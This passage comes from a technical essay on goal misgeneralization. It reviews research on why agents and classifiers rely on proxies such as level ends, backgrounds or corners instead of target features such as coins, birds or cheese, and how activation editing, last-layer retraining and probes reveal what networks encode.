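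Such proofs are rarely possible for a large neural network. But some simple agents have well-understood limits, and these agents can do better at the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at random at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until it is on the same square. Its fitness, which stands for the designer's goal, is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

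The bird learns a model of how its world works and plans with it, but the model uses only the bird's current observation. It therefore leaves out which corridors the bird has just searched, although this would show where the worm cannot be. Singh and colleagues then searched for the reward that would make this bird eat the most worms. The candidates combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place.

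| What the bird receives reward for | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| The best combination they found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird did much worse when rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted than when left to wander. Its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before, and it got stuck. A reward for novelty made it go round the corridors systematically, even though its model was still wrong about the food. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to "compensate for agent limitations". Some of the improvement probably comes from extra information, because the reward for novelty depends on a record of past actions that the bird's model doesn't contain.

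In another of their experiments, the agent had limited time. It had to learn where two boxes were and how to get food out of them, and it got more food over its life if it was also rewarded for opening them. They note that with a long enough life, a reward for eating would have been enough by itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), propose making this part of agent design, with designers choosing the agent's rewards to best serve their own goals.

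These agents are hard to classify. If the worms were made visible, the bird would probably keep touring the corridors competently, which would look like pursuing the wrong goal, even though touring was the best goal for a bird that could not see worms. The case also doesn't fit approximate alignment in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because the bird could represent the goal of eating worms but could not plan for it.

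### Larger networks and misleading cues

If limited capacity pushes networks towards proxies, larger networks should rely on them less. Shah and colleagues note that scaling up the network, its data or its computing power often makes systems more robust, but they leave open how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. Results from research on image classifiers are mixed.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers of increasing size on pictures in which a misleading cue, such as the background, usually matched the right answer. They gave extra weight in training to the rare pictures where it did not. Once the networks were large enough to fit all their training pictures, further increases in size made them worse on new pictures where the cue misled. They suggest that a very large network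 can use the cue for most pictures and memorize the exceptions.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks without the extra weighting and found that larger ones did no worse on the difficult cases and sometimes did better. The improvement was most consistent for networks that had already trained on other data.

The results do not conflict, because the training differed. But a failed network's size is a poor guide to whether it had the capacity for the target. Sagawa and colleagues' smaller networks handled the misleading pictures better than the largest ones, so the largest ones did not fail for lack of capacity. A sibling should therefore be the same size as the agent under investigation.

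### Limits of the reward, not the agent

Sometimes an agent does the wrong thing because no reward of the kind its designers used could have described the right thing. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a language for describing preferences between policies and examines what that language can express. It discusses a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues about Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Suppose a designer sorts all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this sorting if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues proved that every finite environment of the standard kind has some sorting that no Markov reward can express.

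For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions and its designer wants it to turn the same way at both. Left and right earn a and b at the first junction, and c and d at the second. The acceptable policies earn a + c (left, left) and b + d (right, right). The unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

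An agent with a very simple network can turn left at both junctions, so a larger network or a better view of the junctions would not help. If a trained agent turns left and then right, the cause may be a reward that did not rule that out. In that case, the behavior would not count as goal misgeneralization, a term Shah and colleagues reserve for agents that received correct feedback in training. A reward that also depended on the first turn would solve the problem.

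Abel and Ho also describe a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues, that a Markov reward can express preferences exactly when they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rational choice and a fifth axiom about how preferences behave over time. A Markov reward can express the intended goal in CoinRun, because a reward for touching the coin captures exactly what the designers wanted.

The flight-booking program was limited by its three numbers rather than by its reward language, even though what it learns is a reward function. Its training signal was the user's past bookings, which could have shown a dislike of daytime flights if they had included a choice between two trips that differed only in whether the flight was in the daytime. The program's three numbers would have been the same for both trips.

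## When training leaves the target feature unlearned or unused

A network that could have encoded the coin may finish training with no internal state that tracks it, or with one that has little effect on its moves. Either can happen because training changes the network's weights only to reduce its errors, and a proxy that already gives the right answers leaves few errors to reduce.

Most of the evidence on whether the target feature is unlearned or learned but unused comes from classifiers, which are easier to study than game-playing agents because each input has one right answer. If waterbirds nearly always appear over water in the training pictures, a classifier can classify the bird from the background. Here the bird is the target feature and the background is the proxy feature.

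### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier must predict a label y, which is either +1 or −1, from two numbers. The first is the proxy, 3y, and the second is the target, y, so the input is (3, 1) when the label is +1 and (−3, −1) when it is −1. Either number alone is enough to determine the label, but the proxy is three times as large in magnitude.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

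score = w₁ × proxy + w₂ × target

It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let m be the score multiplied by y, so that a large m means a confident right answer. Starting with both weights at zero, training repeatedly changes them to lower the loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Each step makes these changes:

change in w₁ = step size × 3 × 1/(1 + e^m)

change in w₂ = step size × 1 × 1/(1 + e^m)

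The last factor is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label. It is the same in both lines, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂ throughout training. When w₂ is k, w₁ is 3k, and the score for a +1 example is 9k + k = 10k, of which the proxy supplies 90%.

When the two features conflict, with the proxy at 3 and the target at −1, the score is 9k − k = 8k, and the classifier follows the proxy. If the proxy is 0 and the target is −1, the score is −k, which gives the right answer. The classifier uses the target in both cases, but in the first the proxy contributes more to the score.

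The proxy also stops the target's weight from growing. When the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, m is 5 and the probability of the wrong label has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so training has nearly stopped. A classifier trained on the target alone would need a weight of 5 to be equally confident.

Adding even one training example in which the features conflict, such as (−3, 1) with the label +1, changes the solution that training approaches. Classifying every example correctly now requires w₂ to be more than three times w₁. If training continued forever, the proxy's share of the weight would shrink to zero, because logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between the two labels, and here that boundary ignores the proxy. However, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the final layers of real networks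 approached the widest-gap boundary extremely slowly.

### When the network has to build its own detector

The two-feature classifier receives the target feature as an input number, whereas a deep network receives pixels and has to learn to detect birds in its earlier layers. The weights in those layers also change in proportion to the remaining error, so once the network has used the background to bring the error near zero, further training does little to build a bird detector.

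Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out how much is left. Suppose that the proxy and the target agree in a share λ of the training examples, and that the network has already learned to predict from the proxy as well as the proxy allows. It then gives probability λ to the label that the proxy suggests. In the examples where the features agree, its error is 1 − λ, and in the rest its error is λ. The average error is

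λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a useful proxy, the network would start at an error of ½, so the proxy multiplies the pull towards the target by 4λ(1 − λ).

| Share of training examples in which proxy and target agree | Pull towards the target, compared with no useful proxy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

Qiu and colleagues tested this on strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the target was the product of ten entries and the proxy was the product of four others, which is much easier to learn. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the target perfectly, even when the target and proxy agreed 99% of the time. But the time they needed rose sharply once agreement passed a certain level, and with a limited set of examples, networks that learned more slowly also ended up performing worse.

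Different neurons learned the two features, and those that had learned the proxy mostly kept it after the network had mastered the target. Qiu and colleagues infer that a small network may never learn the target, because the proxy has taken up the neurons needed to learn it. This failure would look like a limit of the network's design, although a network of the same size could learn the target if the proxy were absent.

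In CoinRun, the coin was at the end of every training level, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The calculation is for classifiers, so it applies only loosely here. Still, it fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often their agents ran past it.

### Predictivity and availability

In the two-feature example, the proxy and the target were equally reliable, and the network used the proxy because it was larger. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* from its *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right label in the training data. For a feature that is positive or negative, predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from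 the input. A feature is more available if it is larger, if the input repeats it, or if the network has to undo fewer transformations to recover it.

They built artificial data in which they could set both properties. For each example they drew one number for the target and one for the proxy, with the target's predictivity fixed at 0.9. They spread each number over 100 inputs in its own random pattern, multiplied the proxy's pattern by some factor to make it more available, and trained the network on only the sum of the two patterns. They then tested it on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features, including many in which the features conflicted, and measured how much more it relied on the proxy than the statistically best classifier would.

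Networks preferred the more available feature when both had a predictivity of 0.9. If the proxy was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive than the target. When the proxy was 64 times as strong as the target and had a predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased towards it than shallow ones.

The same happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour was a clue to the label. When the circle was much larger than the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue. Size may also explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds. Enlarging the bird in a picture, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each made the network better at naming birds on misleading backgrounds.

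Linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between their layers, showed little bias in these experiments, although the linear classifier in the two-feature example strongly favoured the larger feature. The difference is probably that both features in the example predicted the label perfectly, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well. In the artificial data both features were noisy, so one mixture of them was best, and a linear network could find it whatever the features' sizes.

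Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that linear networks can be biased too, when most of the training examples share the proxy. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can use it to calculate how learning will proceed. The calculation splits what the network has to learn into patterns called eigenfunctions, each learned at its own speed. The error in a pattern with speed s shrinks in proportion to e^(−st) over time t. By the time a pattern with speed 10 has lost all but 0.7% of its error, one with speed 1 still has 61%.

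Lim and colleagues show that, when the data fall into clusters, the patterns that belong to the larger clusters are faster. If 95% of waterbirds are over water, the pattern for "water" is learned early. They also show that the faster patterns keep more influence after training has finished. In a simple case, where the clusters' centres are all at distance 1 from zero and at right angles to each other, the final weight of a cluster that holds a share p of the data is

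p / (v + p)

where v is the average spread (variance) within the clusters. With v = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82, and one with 5% gets 0.33. If v is close to zero, both weights are close to 1 and the advantage disappears. Hermann and colleagues' theory assumed a very small spread, which is why it did not predict this bias.

Lim and colleagues also used the kernel to measure availability in a real image network, and found that the misleading labels were more available than the true ones. But they chose the misleading labels based on the trained network's predictions, so the measurement helps explain a known failure but may not be able to predict a new one.

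### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that a classifier that relies on backgrounds has often learned about birds too. The paper used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A classifier trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird got only 38.4% right on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When tested on the same birds against plain grey, it got 94% right on the type of bird it handled worse. A classifier trained only on birds with grey backgrounds got 95.5%.

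Masking the proxy is an imperfect test because a blank area can itself act as a cue, so they also examined the network's internal states. They replaced the last layer, which turns those states into an answer, and froze everything else. They trained the new layer on a small balanced set of examples in which the proxy no longer predicted the label. The last layer can only take a weighted sum of what the earlier layers produce, so if the new one can name the birds, the earlier layers must already have produced the information it needed.

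| Benchmark | Target | Proxy | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Whether a person is blond | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

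Average accuracy fell a little, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, since the proxy does help with most pictures.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with special methods designed to raise accuracy on the group where a network does worst. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on that group and the best-known special method scored 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. Similarly, on five other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, the special methods kept an advantage of at most one or two points after retraining. Those methods seem to have improved how the networks weighted their features, not the features themselves.

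For these classifiers, "learned but not used" is therefore a better description than "never learned". But the networks in all these comparisons had already trained on other data, such as a large collection of labelled photographs, before they saw the misleading examples. They may have been able to tell birds apart from the beginning. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by leaving out one stage or the other:

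| How the network trained before its last layer was replaced | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| On general photographs, then on the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| On general photographs only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| On the benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, the networks' ability to recognise birds came mostly from earlier training. The benchmark's roughly 4,800 training pictures are too few for a network to learn this from scratch. CelebA has far more, and networks trained on it learned hair colour from the benchmark itself.

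### How much a perfect proxy leaves behind

The game-playing agents are closer to the networks that started from nothing, and in CoinRun the proxy was perfect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested several such networks. In one task, each picture contained a digit whose colour nearly gave away the answer. They varied how often the colour was right:

| How often colour matched the answer in training | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
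|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the misleading colours scored 94.5%. When the colour agreed with the target 95% of the time, the network's answers were much worse, but the information in its internal states had hardly changed. When the colour always agreed with the target, the score was still about 17 points lower even after retraining.

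Another of their experiments suggests that the 77.3% may also overstate what the network learned about the shapes of digits. They made pictures with a 0 or a 1 in the top half, as the proxy, and something harder to recognize in the bottom half, as the target. As a control, they trained a network on the top halves alone, then gave it a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. It got 92.5% when the targets were other digits and 61.4% when they were cars and trucks. It also got 92.1% when they were coats and dresses, so detectors for the strokes of a 0 or a 1 are apparently good enough to tell a coat from a dress.

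When the proxy matched the target in 95% or 99% of training pictures, networks trained on both halves beat the control, a network that had never seen the target, in all three tasks. When the proxy matched the target in every training picture, they beat the control only on digits, scoring about 99% against 92%, and did about as well as the control on clothes and vehicles. If a new last layer can predict the target, the internal states must vary with the target, but only a comparison with a control shows whether training on the target put that information there.

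Du (2023) found a more specific pattern in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*. Du combined handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The correct answer was always what the photograph showed. In training, one digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrowed the answer to two options, and the network needed the photograph only to tell a vehicle from an animal.

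In the test, every digit appeared with every kind of photograph. The network got 49.24% right, about what it would get by relying only on the digit, which was now misleading half the time. When a dog appeared with the digit that had gone with cats in training, the network called it a cat 99% of the time.

Retraining the last layer raised its accuracy to 68.12%. A network that had trained on the photographs alone got 87.75%.

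| Network | Exact answer right | Vehicle or animal right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the misleading digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| The same network with a new last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

The network almost perfectly kept the distinction between vehicles and animals, which it needed in training, but only partly kept the distinction that the digit made unnecessary. When the retrained network correctly placed a picture as a vehicle or an animal, it also chose the right one of the two classes in that group about 70% of the time (68.12 divided by 97.55). Guessing would give 50%, and the network trained on photographs alone managed 89%. By this measure, retraining closed about half of the gap between guessing and 89%.

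Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost some of the information. Alternatively, the network may never have developed good detectors for the difference between a cat and a dog, as one would expect from the calculation by Qiu and colleagues when the proxy is perfect. Both explanations have much the same practical effect for anyone using the network unchanged. The information may also have been present in a form that a weighted sum could not extract, so "partly lost" means only that the last layer could not use some of it.

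### What decides between the two

The share of training examples in which the proxy fails matters most. In the experiments above, a few percent of such examples were usually enough for the network to learn the target, even if it kept relying on the proxy. With no such examples, the outcome depends on how different the target is from the proxy and whether the network needs the target for anything else. The wolf classifier that Shah and colleagues discuss, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), is one of these harder cases, since every wolf in its training pictures was in snow.

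The target's own reliability matters as well. In the benchmarks above, the target always or nearly always gave the right label, while the proxy sometimes failed. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when this is reversed, for example because some of the labels are mistaken and the proxy matches the labels, mistakes included. In their simplified network, the share of the weight that goes to the target is

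proxy's noise / (proxy's noise + target's noise)

where noise is the variance of the random part of each feature's relation to the label. If the target has four times as much noise as the proxy, it gets only a fifth of the weight. Retraining the last layer then has to amplify a faint signal, and amplifies the proxy mixed in with it. In experiments with networks that had already trained on general photographs, further training on such data left their internal states less useful for finding the target than before. A network can therefore lose a target that it once represented, which a test of the finished network alone would not reveal.

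More recently, Hill and colleagues found that the gains from last-layer retraining came mainly from using data in which the groups were better balanced than in the original training set. Earlier researchers had reported gains even from data with the same imbalance, but some methods had balanced the groups indirectly. When the balance was really the same, retraining did not help. Hill and colleagues had first suspected that retraining worked because the network's internal states for its training pictures had collapsed onto a few points, a problem that fresh pictures avoided, but their experiments did not support this.

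The two-feature classifier behaves the same way. Retraining it on more examples of (3, 1) and (−3, −1) would produce weights in the ratio 3 to 1 again. So a new last layer that still follows the proxy is evidence of a missing target feature only if the retraining data separated the target from the proxy.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested whether a reliable but hard target can go unlearned beside several easy, unreliable proxies. He used products of entries like those of Qiu and colleagues, and compared a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with a simpler, fully connected network. When the target was the only feature, both learned it from 8,000 examples, even when it was hidden in a string of 16 entries. Paren then added five proxies that were each right 60% of the time. Both networks fitted almost all of their 8,000 training examples, which they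 could do by memorizing them, but they struggled to learn a perfectly reliable target once its string had 10 entries or more, unless the proxies were extremely simple.

This is a clear case of networks failing to learn something within their capacity, though the proxies also added irrelevant entries to the input, which may account for some of the difficulty. Training on an endless supply of fresh examples, which made memorizing impossible, helped the simpler network but often made the transformer worse. In general, Paren's transformers coped better with unreliable features and worse with hard-to-extract ones. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their design. Still, a result about one kind of network may not hold for another trained on the same data.

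Most of these conditions are unfavourable for a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. No training level separated the coin from the end, and the coin is a small patch next to a large wall. The agent had to tell a buzzsaw from safe ground, but not a coin from the wall beside it. Du's network kept the distinctions it needed and partly lost one it did not need, so one would expect the agent to have good detectors for obstacles and a poor one for coins. Detecting coins is somewhat useful to a network that also estimates its chances of success, as Hilton and colleagues' did, because a coin means that reward is near. But the wall would have predicted the reward just as well, which may be why their coin feature also responded to a coin-coloured shape next to a wall.

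## Looking inside the agent for the target

The expectation that a CoinRun agent has good detectors for obstacles and a poor one for coins comes from how networks learn in general. To find out about a particular agent, a tester has to examine its internal states, in three steps:

1. Find states that vary with the target's position when everything else in the picture stays the same.
2. Change those states by hand and leave the picture alone.
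3. See whether the agent now moves as it would if the target itself had moved.

If the search succeeds and the edit changes the agent's moves, the agent detects the target and uses that information. If the edit changes nothing, either the agent does not use the information or the tester edited too little of it. If the search finds nothing, the tester has to judge whether it was thorough enough to be evidence that the information is absent.

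These states are *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In a network that processes pictures, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each grid lines up roughly with the picture, so a high number in its upper left corner usually means that whatever the channel responds to is in the upper left of the picture.

### The critic's estimate

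Langosco and colleagues examined their CoinRun agent through its critic. The agent's network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. The actor and critic share the layers that process the picture but have separate final layers.

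The critic's estimates were averaged over 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. A visible coin made no detectable difference at any stage.

So the critic did not use the coin, but the agent may still have detected it. The shared layers could contain a coin detector whose signal has no effect on the critic's final layers. The result also does not show what the actor used, because the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. On the levels with a passable end wall, the actor always kept going right, but the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

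In another test, they calculated how sensitive the critic's estimate was to a small change in each pixel. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but the coin sometimes stood out too, and they allow that it may be "somewhat important". This is compatible with the earlier result, because a coin that raised the estimate in some pictures and lowered it in others would have little effect on average.

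### Two reasons for a weak coin signal

The critic in Hilton and colleagues' agent did respond to coins. To find the critic's features, they took a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and calculated how much each activation in one middle layer had raised or lowered the critic's estimate. They then grouped the activations that tended to raise or lower it together.

The coin feature that they found this way was not purely a coin detector, because it also responded to a white square that the game paints in the corner of the picture when the agent is running right at full speed. The agent is always in the middle of the picture and the coin was always at the end of the level, so no picture had a coin in its left half. The layer applies the same filters everywhere, so it would probably respond to a coin on the left too, but the later layers have not been trained to use that signal.

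Hilton and colleagues also give a toy calculation that shows why the coin's contribution is hard to determine when coins and long walls always appear together. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the same estimates in training, but a coin in the middle of a level would raise the estimate by 1, 3 or 0 points respectively. Langosco and colleagues' critic seems to have learned something close to the version that adds nothing for the coin.

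When jbkjr and Langosco ran Hilton and colleagues' agent on levels with moved coins, they no longer found a distinct coin feature. Jacob Hilton replied that the coin signal could have become weaker for two reasons, which are easiest to see from how the method calculates a feature's contribution to the critic's estimate:

contribution = activation × average sensitivity of the estimate to that activation

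The average covers all values from zero up to the actual activation. Suppose that a coin at the end of a level gives the feature an activation of 4, with a sensitivity of 0.5, so that it adds 2 points. In the middle of a level, a coin adds only 0.5 points. That could happen in two ways:

- The activation falls to 1 and the sensitivity stays at 0.5. The lower layers respond less to a coin without a wall beside it, so the agent has not properly learned to detect coins.
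- The activation stays at 4 and the sensitivity falls to 0.125. The lower layers detect the coin as well as before, but the upper layers give it less weight, so the agent detects the coin and mostly does not use it.

Hilton thought a mixture of the two was likely.

As a check, he also proposed choosing the features on the original levels and then calculating their contributions on the levels with moved coins. jbkjr and Langosco had used the levels with moved coins for both steps, so they might have left out a coin feature that had become weaker there. To separate the two reasons, a tester would also have to compare the activation and the sensitivity on both kinds of level, since the contribution combines them.

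The agent had also trained on an older version of the game than the one used to test it. The newer version lacks the squares in the corner that show the agent's speed, so some of the change in its features may have had nothing to do with coins. Feature labels can mislead too, because researchers choose them by looking at the pictures that activate a feature most. Hilton and colleagues labelled one feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All the pictures that activated it most contained buzzsaws, yet in play it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

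Editing the network is a stronger test than naming its features. Besides blinding their agent to buzzsaws, Hilton and colleagues removed the feature for enemies moving left. Failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69% of levels, while failures caused by buzzsaws stayed at about 0.37%. An edit that had only damaged the network would have raised both. They did not remove the coin feature, which would have shown whether it affected where the agent went or only the critic's estimate.

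### A maze agent that tracks its target

One of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents provides much better evidence. They trained fifteen, placing the cheese in a top-right region that grew from 1×1 squares for the first agent to 15×15 for the last. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the agent trained with the 5×5 region. This agent sees the whole maze from above in a single picture and has no memory.

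The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the 5×5 region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. This rate is high for an agent used as an example of ignoring cheese, and it already suggests that the agent can detect cheese.

The agent's choice between cheese and corner was also partly predictable. A simple statistical model predicted it correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The model used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The last is surprising, because a cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away, and an agent that planned the shortest route would care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that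 seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to go for it.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in all. By eye, they picked out 11 channels whose high activations moved when the cheese did.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those the network had produced for a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location. They also carry something else, since otherwise the replacement would have had no effect when the cheese was in the same place.

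As a control, they made the same replacement in 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Other maze has its cheese in the same place | Other maze has its cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

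The cheese's position mattered only for the channels that track it, and it mattered less than Mini and colleagues would have expected if those channels carried only that information. Averaging over every square probably hides some of the effect, because a change matters most at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

One test set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to a high value at a chosen position. The agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze, passing the real cheese on the way. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner, just as it sometimes passes real cheese without any intervention.

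Mini and colleagues scored this by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each correct step towards the chosen square, which makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13×13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found. If they had only deleted the 11 channels and seen the agent still go for cheese, they could have wrongly concluded that the channels did not matter.

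This agent had to detect cheese to do well in training, because going to the corner brought it only to the region containing the cheese. An agent whose cheese is always in the same square does not need to detect it. Agents trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region did not pursue it when it was outside the top-right 5×5 area, but agents trained with regions of 3×3 or larger did, at least sometimes.

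The CoinRun agent is more like the 1×1 maze agent, because its coin was always at the end of the level. So the finding that the 5×5 agent tracks its target doesn't carry over to either of them.

### Belief or motivation

The researchers first described this work online as finding part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why channel 55 was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since one would expect that belief to change when the cheese moves.

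Members of the team gave two replies. The first was that the channels do different jobs. For example, editing channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55, and each channel seemed to start a slightly different computation that drew the agent to cheese under slightly different conditions. On this view, a channel is more like a switch for one kind of pursuit than an entry on a map. The second reply was that any motivation must consist of simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation by itself. By this reasoning, a channel that attracts the agent by marking the cheese's position is part of the agent's motivation.

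Some of their own results fit the belief reading better. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. The vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. A vector that reduced a general desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

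Adding the vector did not make the agent pursue the cheese more. This suggests that the vector encodes a belief that the cheese is there rather than a desire for it. Adding more desire should have had some effect, but a second signal that the cheese is there adds nothing when the agent can already see it. This interpretation isn't quite complete, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese had different effects.

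The commenter also doubted that editing beliefs would be a good way to control more capable agents, because it is hard to predict how a changed belief will affect a complicated plan. The team member who replied agreed.

On either reading, the failure occurs in an agent that represents the cheese, because the channels vary with the cheese's position and the rest of the network uses them. The two readings differ on where the fault lies. If the channels hold a belief, that belief was presumably correct in many of the mazes where the agent walked to the corner instead, and the fault came later in the network.

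### Channels that point the way

Another researcher looked for that later fault in the same agent's last image-processing layer, close to its output. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese began by going up in one and right in the other. Activations that were the same in both mazes could not have caused the choice of direction. Those in channel 121 differed greatly, adding up to about 35 when the way to the cheese was up and to about 10 or less when it was not. Channel 73 did the same for going right.

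In larger random mazes, a high total in channel 73 meant "go right" to the rest of the network, whether or not this was a good idea. The researcher collected cases where the agent stood at a fork and the total was above 30:

| Position of the cheese | Agent goes right, and the cheese is that way | Agent goes right, and the corner is that way |
|---|---|---|
| In the region used in training | 98% | 0% |
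| Elsewhere | 33% | 65% |

So the agent did what the channel indicated equally often in both conditions. The channel reliably pointed to the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, but it often pointed to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. (The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because forks tend to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region.)

To test whether such channels cause the behaviour, the researcher put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up is seldom useful, and set channel 121 to zero throughout. The agent then reached the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. Removing part of the network made the agent better at the intended goal, which is hard to explain if it had merely lacked an ability.

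No single channel causes the whole failure. Setting the 16 most important channels of this kind to zero changed the agent's moves considerably in the pair of mazes used to find them, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. The researcher did not trace how the network turns the cheese's position in the middle layers into a direction near the output. The researcher guessed that the agent learned to go to the corner early in training and to the cheese later, and that the rest of training never fully removed the earlier habit.

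Given both studies, this agent is a good example of one that encodes the target but only partly acts on it. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is easier to accept that this agent is capable of reaching cheese outside the corner than that the CoinRun agent is capable of fetching moved coins.

### What a probe's success or failure means

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by looking at them, but most information in a network can't be found this way. A more general method is to train a small separate model, called a *probe*, to predict something such as the coin's position from the network's activations.

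A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Last-layer retraining, a form of probing, recovered information about birds from classifiers that had relied on the background. In a game, a probe's success may be even weaker evidence. The CoinRun picture contains the coin, so a large enough probe could find the coin in the first layer's activations, or in the pixels. The probe would then have learned to detect coins on its own, and its success would be little evidence of what the rest of the network can use.

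Like a retrained last layer, a probe needs training data that separate the target from the proxy. Otherwise it can get the right answer by detecting the wall instead.

A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. The tester may have looked in the wrong layer or used too few examples, or the network may hold the information in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

Several controls make the results easier to interpret:

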